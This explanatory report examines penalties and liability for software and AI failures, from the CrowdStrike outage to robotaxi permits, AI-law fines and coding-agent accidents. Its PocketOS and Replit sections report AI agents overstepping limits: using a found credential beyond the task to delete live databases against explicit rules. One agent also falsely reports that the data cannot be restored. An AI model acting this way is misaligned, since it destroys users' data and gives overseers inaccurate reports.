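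Proving that a chatbot directly caused harm can still be difficult. After the CrowdStrike outage, crash reports from customers' machines showed the fault. When someone harms himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, a court has to separate the chatbot's influence from his illness, his circumstances and what other people said to him.

State governments have also begun to sue over this kind of harm. At least eight American states were suing OpenAI by mid-November 2026, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. California's suit, filed that month, concerns an attack by OpenAI's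 agents on another company.

A state can often sue under its consumer protection laws without showing that the company owed a duty of care to a particular victim. It can also sue on behalf of many people whose individual claims would be too small to pursue or too hard to prove. The pending state suits could therefore cost OpenAI more than a series of private claims would, but they have not yet led to a lasting penalty.

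Even successful injury claims may be small beside a large company's revenue. At an illustrative $5 million per claim, a company with CrowdStrike's $4.24 billion in annual subscriptions would have to lose about 85 claims in a year to pay out a tenth of that revenue. A single claim could cost that much if a jury added large punitive damages, which depend on how badly the company behaved as well as on the victim's loss.

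### What wider liability would have cost CrowdStrike

Legislators could let more people sue over software failures while capping the total a company pays. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed making software companies liable for security flaws in their products. The proposal would let victims recover economic damages above $75,000 and cap a company's liability at 15 percent of its annual revenue.

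Musser points out that the proposal doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each claimant or to all claimants combined. If 425 large companies could each claim up to 15 percent of the supplier's annual revenue, the supplier could owe almost 64 times that revenue. If the limit covered all claims combined, the first companies to win judgments could use up all the money, so every victim would have a reason to sue immediately.

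The CrowdStrike outage shows how much a limit of this size would matter, although it was not a security breach. Fifteen percent of CrowdStrike's $4.24 billion revenue is $636 million. Added to the $241 million that the outage had already cost the company, this is about 16 percent of the Fortune 500's estimated loss, slightly below the 18.5 percent at which the illustrative precaution pays for itself. A limit of about 18 percent of revenue would have reached that level, and CrowdStrike could probably have survived it. But the $75,000 threshold would still have excluded the passengers.

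Musser prefers a single compulsory class action. The company would pay a fixed share of its annual profits into a fund, and a court would divide the money among everyone with a claim. Large customers could not leave the group to sue for more, so passengers and small businesses would have a better chance of receiving something.

Even a fund that took all of CrowdStrike's profits would have raised very little. The company made a profit of $72 million in the year before the outage, or 1.3 percent of the loss it was estimated to have caused, and then lost money in each of the next two financial years. Many fast-growing technology companies also report losses, so a share of revenue would be a more reliable base for the fund than profits.

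A narrower law could begin with software in medical devices and self-driving vehicles, where Musser thinks the risk of injury is high and mass failures are less likely. Such a law would give their makers a stronger reason to prevent injuries, but it would not have helped Delta recover its lost revenue or passengers recover their hotel bills.

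## When regulators have imposed heavy penalties and when they have not

A regulator doesn't have to show that it lost money or that a company owed it a duty of care, so it can act where passengers and other third parties can't sue. But it needs a law that gives it power over the company. After CrowdStrike crashed airlines' computers, American officials had clearer powers over the airlines than over CrowdStrike.

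### What officials did after the outage

On 22 July 2024, three days after the outage, a House committee asked George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, to testify. The company replied that Adam Meyers was the appropriate witness, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI* (2024). Meyers told the hearing in September that CrowdStrike was "deeply sorry". *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec on global outage* (2024), from the Office of Rep. Luttrell, noted that this was the only hearing Congress had scheduled on the outage by then. Meyers publicly explained how the company released its channel files, but congressional committees have no power to impose fines.

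The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can both seek penalties, have also questioned CrowdStrike. Reuters' *CrowdStrike hit by weak forecast, US government request for information* (2025) reported that American regulators had asked about the outage and about certain transactions. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to April 2026, identifies the two agencies. They are asking partly about how CrowdStrike counted revenue from deals with certain customers. An SEC fine over those figures would punish CrowdStrike for what it told investors and would give it no new reason to test a channel file.

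CrowdStrike also mentions inquiries from other, unnamed authorities but discloses no fine from any of them. A fine large enough to matter would normally appear in that report, so it seems that nearly two years after the outage, no regulator had imposed one.

The best-known official investigation into the outage concerned Delta, a CrowdStrike customer. Within days of the outage, Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, opened an inquiry into whether the airline was looking after its passengers (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). His department enforces rules on how airlines treat travellers, and those rules do not cover CrowdStrike.

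The department closed the inquiry in November 2025 without seeking a penalty, but the decision became public only in June 2026, when Politico reported it. A spokesperson said Delta had given prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage, according to Reuters. Delta's passengers dispute this in their lawsuit, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

The same department treated Southwest Airlines more harshly. After its schedule collapsed over the Christmas holidays in 2022, Southwest agreed to a $140 million settlement. By December 2025 a new administration was reversing some of its predecessor's penalties. It waived $11 million of what Southwest owed and $16.7 million that American Airlines owed over its treatment of disabled passengers. Delta's lighter treatment may therefore be due as much to the change of administration as to anything Delta did for its customers.

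### Six earlier failures

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, both developed and deployed the software that failed. In July 2012 it incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. The mistake activated an old function that Knight no longer used but had never removed, and which couldn't detect when an order had been filled. The SEC (2013) found that the program sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes on 1 August while trying to fill 212. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error, but nobody acted on them.

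The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule requiring firms with direct market access to guard against mistaken orders. The fine hardly mattered by then. The trading losses had taken the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reported that it had become part of KCG Holdings.

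Knight's case is hard to reconcile with the view that larger penalties would prevent most failures. Knight overlooked 97 emails even though its own money was at risk. Much of the money it lost went to the firms on the other side of its trades, so s, the share of the harm that it bore, was close to 100 percent and may have been higher.

Equifax, which keeps credit records on most American adults, bore much less of the harm it caused. In March 2017 it received a warning about a serious flaw in its software. Its security team ordered a repair within 48 hours, but nobody checked that it was done. Hackers took data on about 147 million people before Equifax noticed in July, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019). Most of the victims had never bought anything from the company. Maryland's attorney general said that people had not chosen to deal with Equifax, according to IAPP, an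 association of privacy professionals.

Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million over the data breach it disclosed in 2017. Up to $425 million was for consumers, $175 million went to states and territories, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received $100 million as a *civil penalty*, which is money a company pays the state for breaking a law. The total was 17 to 21 percent of Equifax's annual revenue of about $3.4 billion, but less than $5 for each person affected. A class-action settlement also required at least $1 billion of spending on data security, according to Claims Journal's *Equifax Agrees to Pay $700 Million to Settle U.S. Breach Probe* (2019). The shares lost more than a third of their value within days of the disclosure but had regained nearly all of it by the time of the settlement. The payment was arguably large enough to count as a lasting penalty,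 though the share price alone would not have shown it.

The British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform malfunctioned, and some of the bank's 5.2 million customers had trouble until December. Two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million after a 30 percent discount for settling, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England. The regulators found that TSB had failed to manage the risks of relying on its main technology supplier. The supplier contributed to the failure, but the regulators fined the bank, which held the licence.

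One of the regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for breaching a conduct rule for senior managers (*Final Notice*, 2023). The fine was much smaller than the bank's, but Abarca owed it himself, whereas shareholders bear a company's fine. Executives can also lose their jobs, as Equifax's chief executive did. In July 2024 Foley, in *CrowdStrike in cursed grip of corporate klutz club*, found it hard to imagine the same happening to Kurtz, a founder who held 20 percent of the votes, and Kurtz still runs the company.

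Boeing's failure was the deadliest of the six. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed two 737 MAX aircraft into dives in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021), prosecutors accused Boeing of hiding details of MCAS from the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots' manuals and training left them out. The 737 MAX could not carry passengers in the United States for 20 months.

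In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal fine, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The remaining $1.77 billion, about seven times the fine, compensated airlines that had bought the aircraft.

In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the criminal charge against Boeing in return for another $1.1 billion. This included a second fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and about $455 million for Boeing to spend on its own safety and compliance, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administration's decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and requires no independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor wrote that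 the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but held that he had no authority to refuse it, according to Insurance Journal. The Fifth Circuit (2026) left his decision in place.

SolarWinds, an American software company, paid no fine in the case brought against it by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to its network-management software and used them to break into the networks of government agencies and companies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, mainly alleging that they had misled investors about how well the company protected itself. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

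Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is the only one of the six whose failure was an AI incident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

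California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The agency considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide. It later paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities and admitted to prosecutors that it had sent a false report to the federal road safety agency. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

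General Motors attributed Cruise's closure to the time and money that expansion would take and to growing competition. Cruise was losing a great deal of money before the accident, and General Motors might have given up on it anyway. But the suspension took Cruise's cars off the road while its rival Waymo kept carrying passengers, which must have made catching up more expensive. Cruise would meet the definition of a lasting penalty even without the closure, because it did not regain its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California. It is the clearest case so far against the claim that AI failures seldom bring lasting penalties.

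| Company | Harm | Main power that officials used | Official penalty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Lost $460 million of its own money | Rule on access to the stock market | $12 million | Became part of another company |
| Equifax, 2017 | Hackers took 147 million people's data | Consumer protection and financial privacy laws | $575–700 million, mostly for consumers | Shares recovered within two years |
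| TSB, 2018 | Months of disrupted banking | Rules for licensed banks | £48.65 million | Kept its licence |
| Boeing, 2018–19 | 346 deaths | Grounding and a criminal charge | 20 months' grounding, then $3.6 billion in two deals | Charge dropped |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Hackers entered customers' networks | Investor protection law | None | SEC dropped the case |
| Cruise, 2023 | One serious injury | Driving permits | Suspension and about $2.1 million | Owner closed the robotaxi business |
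| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers crashed | Requests for information | None disclosed | Sales kept growing |

### Licences, specific laws and deaths

The grounding of the 737 MAX and the suspension of Cruise hurt the companies more than the fines that followed. Boeing's two criminal fines total less than 1 percent of its revenue in any recent year. This supports the idea that companies suffer most when a regulator can withdraw their permission to operate.

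But regulators could also have withdrawn permission from Knight and TSB, and they chose to fine them instead. One reason may be that a ban would have hurt other people. Airlines can fly other aircraft and San Franciscans can take a taxi, but closing a bank would have made things worse for the customers the regulators wanted to protect. Ordering CrowdStrike to switch off its sensor would have had the same drawback, because its customers relied on it to keep intruders out. The power to withdraw permission is therefore a weaker threat against a supplier that its customers can't do without.

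Whether a law covers the particular harm seems to affect whether officials penalise a company more than how much it pays. The SEC had a rule about mistaken orders and settled with Knight within 15 months. It had no comparable rule about protecting software updates when it sued SolarWinds, so it relied mostly on what the company had told investors, and it eventually dropped the case.

Even when such a law exists, the regulator may not be able to fine companies for breaking it. In the Equifax case, the FTC had a rule on how financial companies must protect customers' data, but Congress had given the agency no power to impose fines under it. Joe Simons, the agency's chairman, complained about this on the day of the settlement. The states and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau obtained the civil penalties instead. The FTC's lack of power still matters because in 2026 it began investigating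 OpenAI and Anthropic under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which also doesn't allow fines for most first offences.

Deaths only partly explain the size of the penalties. Boeing is the only company in the table whose software caused deaths, and its total bill was the largest, but Equifax paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a failure that physically hurt nobody. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by deceiving the aviation regulator, not with causing the deaths.

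Deception may be a better predictor than any of these. Boeing and Cruise both kept information from the regulators that decided whether their vehicles were safe, and both lost permission to operate. A regulator can't inspect every line of code, so it depends on what the company tells it. Once it stops believing the company, stopping the vehicles may be the only safe choice. But regulators grounded Boeing's planes because of the crashes, and lifted the grounding before prosecutors charged the company. Seven well-known cases are also too few to separate this explanation from the others, and failures become well known partly because officials punish them.

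### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In the autumn of 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

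Waymo says its cars hit nothing in the construction zone and nobody was hurt. The DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything, although it had accused Cruise of doing so. The agency used its authority over Waymo's permit because the cars kept entering work zones after the company had tried to correct the problem.

The agency also had an option between doing nothing and closing the service. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that it added the freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for both commercial rides and driverless testing. The cars could still use ordinary streets. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although California's order does not apply in other states. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Its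 cars still provided more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reported that the order stays in force until Waymo fixes the problem. That gives the company a different incentive from a fine, because the sooner it fixes the problem, the sooner it can sell freeway rides. Repairing a product doesn't reduce a fine the company has already paid.

By early December, California's ban on Waymo's freeway rides was less than a month old, too recent to count as a lasting penalty. It would count if it lasted into late 2027. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. The company had recovered from the first.

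Most AI products don't need a permit that a regulator could restrict. A company can sell a chatbot or a programming agent in the United States without a regulator's approval, even if the agent can delete a customer's database. If the product causes harm, an agency usually has to go to court, show that the company broke an existing law and ask a judge to order a change. By contrast, the DMV changed Waymo's permit first, and Waymo has to satisfy the agency before its cars can use freeways again.

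Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models don't need a licence, but the European Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would be a much heavier penalty than most fines.

### Fines in AI laws and the size of the companies

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish how they manage serious risks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the act covers.

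California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act both cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the cap is €15 million or 3 percent for most violations, including those by developers of general-purpose models, and €35 million or 7 percent for practices the Act bans. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers security software like CrowdStrike's and many other digital products, sets the cap at €15 million or 2.5 percent for breaches of its main security requirements. Most of its duties begin in December 2027.

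The yardstick shows how strong an incentive these fines create. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, and a precaution would lower the chance of a serious violation by 5 percentage points, the same d as in the earlier illustration. If the regulator always imposed the maximum fine, the developer could justify spending up to 5 percent of that amount on the precaution.

| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Share of revenue | Precaution the fine would justify |
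|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $50,000 |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $50,000 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | $500 million | 2.5% | $25 million |
| EU AI Act, most violations | $600 million | 3% | $30 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | $1.4 billion | 7% | $70 million |

The American fines would barely cover a few weeks of one engineer's time. Only the fine for banned practices is large enough to justify the illustrative $50 million precaution, and it would not apply to an ordinary software failure. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If the developer expected to pay a quarter of the maximum 3 percent fine on average, that would justify spending $7.5 million.

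The size of a penalty depends heavily on how the regulator counts violations. In United's insurance dispute, counting stranded passengers instead of cancelled flights made the possible penalties 125 times as large. Under SB 53, a developer that failed to report an incident would presumably be committing one violation, however many people the incident harmed.

The state laws also penalize developers only for failing to publish their plans, follow them or report what went wrong, so a developer that does all three can cause a large loss without breaking the law. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that deleted one shop's customer records would fall far below that threshold.

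Reporting duties could still make other penalties heavier. Customers can't leave over a failure they never hear about, and an injured person needs evidence to sue. CrowdStrike could hardly have hidden a fault that put blue screens in airports around the world, but an AI developer may be the only party that knows its agent failed. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might find a problem that the developer missed or chose not to report.

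The EU's larger fines depend on duties that are still coming into force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include many that affect people's jobs or safety, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU's separate Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products and carries no such fines.

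### Proposals in Congress

Three bills in Congress would give federal officials some of the power over AI developers that the DMV has over Waymo. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

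The third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could help people like the stranded airline passengers, depending on the final wording. If liability covered only injuries and damaged property, a business that lost a week's sales because of someone else's AI agent would probably still get no compensation. The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

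### The case against larger fines

A fine can be too large as well as too small. A company has the right incentive to prevent a failure when its total losses from that failure would equal the harm, L. It already bears s × L through lost customers, lawsuits and its own costs, so the ideal fine is the remainder, (1 − s) × L. For Knight, this remainder was about zero, and the SEC's $12 million fine added little to an incentive that was already strong enough.

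For CrowdStrike, the same formula gives an unworkable ideal fine of about $5.2 billion, because the company has borne about 4.5 percent of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. That is more than its customers paid for a year's subscriptions at the time. A fine that large might have closed a company whose product thousands of organisations still relied on. FTC officials had a similar concern about Equifax. "We didn't want to bankrupt them," said Maneesha Mithal of the FTC, who wanted the company to have money left to improve its security.

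A smaller fine could still have made the illustrative precaution worthwhile for CrowdStrike, since it pays for itself if a failure costs the company $1 billion. The outage cost CrowdStrike about $241 million, so a fine of about $760 million would have made up the difference. That is 18 percent of its annual subscriptions, well above the highest percentage in the EU's laws. Full liability would be ruinous, as critics of larger fines say, but the fines now in force are far below that level.

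Fines may also discourage developers from reporting serious faults they find. The more a developer would have to pay for a fault, the more it gains by staying silent, and a $1 million fine for failing to report does little to change that. Suppose a report would lead to $100 million in fines and damages, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else ever discovers the fault. Staying silent then saves the developer $50 million on average, while fines for not reporting average only $500,000. Raising penalties for failures without also raising penalties for concealment could therefore leave regulators knowing less. Cruise was punished for hiding part of its accident, but other companies may have hidden theirs successfully.

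Restricting a product can also cause harm if the alternative is more dangerous. Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If its freeway passengers now ride with human drivers instead, California's ban could lead to more injuries than it prevents. But Waymo's figure comes from the company and covers all its driving, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe around road workers on a freeway. The DMV had to decide before anyone had been hit, when crash statistics couldn't have shown whether they were.

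Money paid to the state also doesn't help victims unless the settlement sets some aside for them, as Equifax's did. A company near bankruptcy may be unable to pay both its fine and compensation. Courts or legislators could put victims first, but the government would then receive less money or receive it later.

A higher maximum penalty doesn't guarantee a higher actual penalty either. The transportation department waived parts of two airlines' penalties after an election, and the SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds after two years in court. An AI developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard has to guess who will run the agency when it considers a penalty for not having one, which may be years later. TSB was penalized more than four years after its computers failed.

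## Tracing fault when an AI tool was involved

Before a company can be penalised for a failure, someone has to establish that it was at fault. After the CrowdStrike outage this took hours, because the company admitted the same day that a single file it had written and sent out had crashed the machines. Its lawyers have since disputed how much it owes, but not that the file came from CrowdStrike.

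AI failures often involve three or four companies, each of which controlled a different part of what went wrong. The companies may agree on nearly everything that happened and still disagree about who should have prevented it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, meaning an AI model that can run commands as well as write code, deleted the company's live database. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

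The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched unrelated files and found an access token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Such tokens work like passwords for programs. Crane had created this one to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete stored data. The agent used it to send Railway one command, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume that held the live database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared too, and all this took nine seconds.

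The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

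| Party | What it controlled | What it said | What it paid or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where the agent worked, where the token was stored, its own backups | Cursor and Railway were to blame | Days of disruption and repair work |
| Anysphere | Cursor's safety rules and requests for approval | No statement found by Tom's Hardware | No payment mentioned in that week's accounts |
| Anthropic | The model's behaviour | No statement found by Tom's Hardware | No payment mentioned in that week's accounts |
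| Railway | What tokens allowed, how fast deletions took effect, off-site backups | Its API should have allowed an undo | The work of recovery; no compensation mentioned |
| Car rental firms | None of these | Not quoted | A weekend of manual work |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's powers. Crane writes that every Railway token carried full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab answers that customers could create narrower ones, including tokens for a single project. But he concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. If he is right, PocketOS could have chosen a safer token, but Railway had made that choice harder than it needed to be.

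Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and concluded that his were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover anything.

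Crane's headline refers to text that the agent generated when he asked why it had deleted the data. The text listed the safety rules the agent had broken and described the deletion as a guess that only the test environment would be affected. This is weaker evidence of the cause than it seems, because a language model generates such an answer from the text of the session. It can describe the commands accurately, but it has no separate record of what led it to produce them. Railway's confirmation that it received the command is better evidence of what happened. The CrowdStrike failure was also easier to reproduce. Engineers there could load the faulty file on a test machine and watch Windows crash again, whereas a second run of Crane's task might delete nothing.

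### Why shared fault weakens the incentive

Several precautions could have saved the database. Cursor could have required a person to approve the command, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to stop and ask.

Suppose accidents like this one do $100,000 of expected harm a year, and any one of the four companies could prevent them for $40,000. Society would gain $60,000 if one of them paid for the precaution. But if each company expects to bear a quarter of the harm, the precaution would save it only $25,000, so none of them will pay. Each also has a reason to wait for one of the others to act.

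One answer is to hold the company that could most easily have prevented the accident responsible for the whole loss. At PocketOS that was probably Railway. It already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, and within days of the accident it applied the same delay to deletions by programs. Abdelwahab points out that customers' automated scripts had relied on immediate deletion, so the change had a drawback, but Railway evidently thought it worthwhile. The easiest precaution is harder to identify before an accident, when every company can reasonably expect the others' safeguards to work.

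Contracts can also assign responsibility in advance. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, as in force in September 2026, make users responsible for any harm, including data loss, if they switch on the feature that runs code without review. Customers without a negotiated contract can recover at most six months' fees or $100, whichever is more. A team that paid $500 a month could therefore recover no more than $3,000, even for an accident that was entirely Cursor's fault.

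The accident did not stop SpaceX from buying Anysphere for $60 billion, a purchase it completed on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). The price is weak evidence of how investors judged the accident, because SpaceX had secured an option at that figure in April. But SpaceX could instead have paid $10 billion for a partnership, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026), and it announced the full purchase in June, when the deletion was already public.

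### Three other failures and what the companies paid

alexeyondata (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a similar accident two months before Crane's and blames himself. He runs an online course platform and was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website. The agent advised him to keep the two systems separate. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left the file that listed his existing systems on his old computer. When he copied it across, the agent loaded it and then ran a command that destroyed everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work.

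Amazon, alexeyondata's cloud provider, restored his database 24 hours later. He now pays about 10 percent more for cloud services because he upgraded his support plan to get help quickly. Crane and alexeyondata both gave an agent more access than it needed, and both lost their visible backups. But Crane published a list of his suppliers' failures, while alexeyondata published a list of his own mistakes. A court or regulator that learned about AI accidents only from users' complaints would not find out about alexeyondata's.

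Fewer parties could be blamed at Replit, which sells both a coding agent and the hosting for what the agent builds. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then generated a false statement that he could not restore the data, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. Lemkin had reported spending about $600 on top of his subscription in his first few days, so the refund was probably between hundreds and a few thousand dollars.

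Deloitte Australia paid more, although its failure destroyed nothing. The Australian government had paid it about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises people on welfare. In 2025 an academic found that the report cited research that did not exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee, about A$98,000. That was roughly 22 percent of the contract but a trivial part of Deloitte Australia's revenue, which is billions of dollars a year.

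Deloitte deployed the AI tool and put its name on the report, so the government did not have to show whether the model, the person who wrote the instructions or the person who checked the references had caused the errors. The government had bought a faulty report from one company, and that company refunded part of the price. Fault is much easier to trace when the victim has a single supplier that promised a particular result.

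### Who answers for an agent's acts

In American law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so Cursor isn't one, even though programmers call it an agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of court decisions, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program has no money and nobody can sue it, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company.

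A company isn't automatically liable for everything its AI agent does. If a clerk carelessly deletes a customer's records at work, the employer is normally liable even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. No equally settled rule covers software. The claimant usually has to show that a company was careless, broke a contract or sold a defective product. A company that took reasonable care may therefore owe nothing for an AI agent's mistake, even though it would normally have to pay if an employee made the same one.

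The law is stricter about agreements. Almost every state has adopted a uniform law on electronic transactions that lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A business whose agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50 can't get out of the order merely because no employee approved it.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that other people share the blame.

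The second argument would matter in a case like Crane's. In negligence claims, most states divide damages according to each party's share of fault. If a jury valued PocketOS's loss at $100,000 and found the company 40 percent responsible because it left the token in a file, PocketOS could collect at most $60,000 from the others. In many states, it would get nothing if its share were above half. The rental firms, which had no part in the accident, would probably have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS, because the economic loss rule makes it hard to sue the other companies over lost business.

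Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, also rejects the idea that an AI agent is an independent actor. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), reports that Ferguson promised at a Reuters event on 25 September to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had said a system had escaped human control, the records later showed it following its instructions.

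The PocketOS case does not fit that last remark, because Crane had given the agent written safety rules and it broke them. But Brinsa points out that the agent never exceeded the access people had given it. Ferguson can still be right about responsibility even where he is wrong about the facts, because people chose the model, stored the token and decided that Railway's system would delete data without asking for confirmation.

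In September 2024, Ferguson, as a commissioner, dissented when the FTC brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. But he supported a case the FTC brought the same day against DoNotPay, which the agency accused of deceiving customers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

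On that reasoning, the FTC would have a stronger case against a coding tool's maker over its advertising than over the deletion. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He also writes that in December 2025 a member of the Cursor team acknowledged a "critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. The FTC would have to show that the advertising misled customers, and an accurate warning elsewhere in the documentation might make that harder. Ferguson was also only describing how he wants to use existing powers, and Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs his remarks.

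Earlier accidents could also help an injured customer show that the harm was foreseeable, which companies often dispute in negligence cases. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, suggests that jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Every published case of a deleted database makes it harder for the next company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen one. But a customer that has read about PocketOS also has less excuse for leaving a powerful token where an agent can find it.

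### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several American computer systems failed within about a week. Microsoft's email service went down, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, bank customers had trouble reaching their money, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises an explanation first published by the Washington Sun. Three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for security flaws found by AI models had overwhelmed the systems. Organisations were rushing to repair the flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

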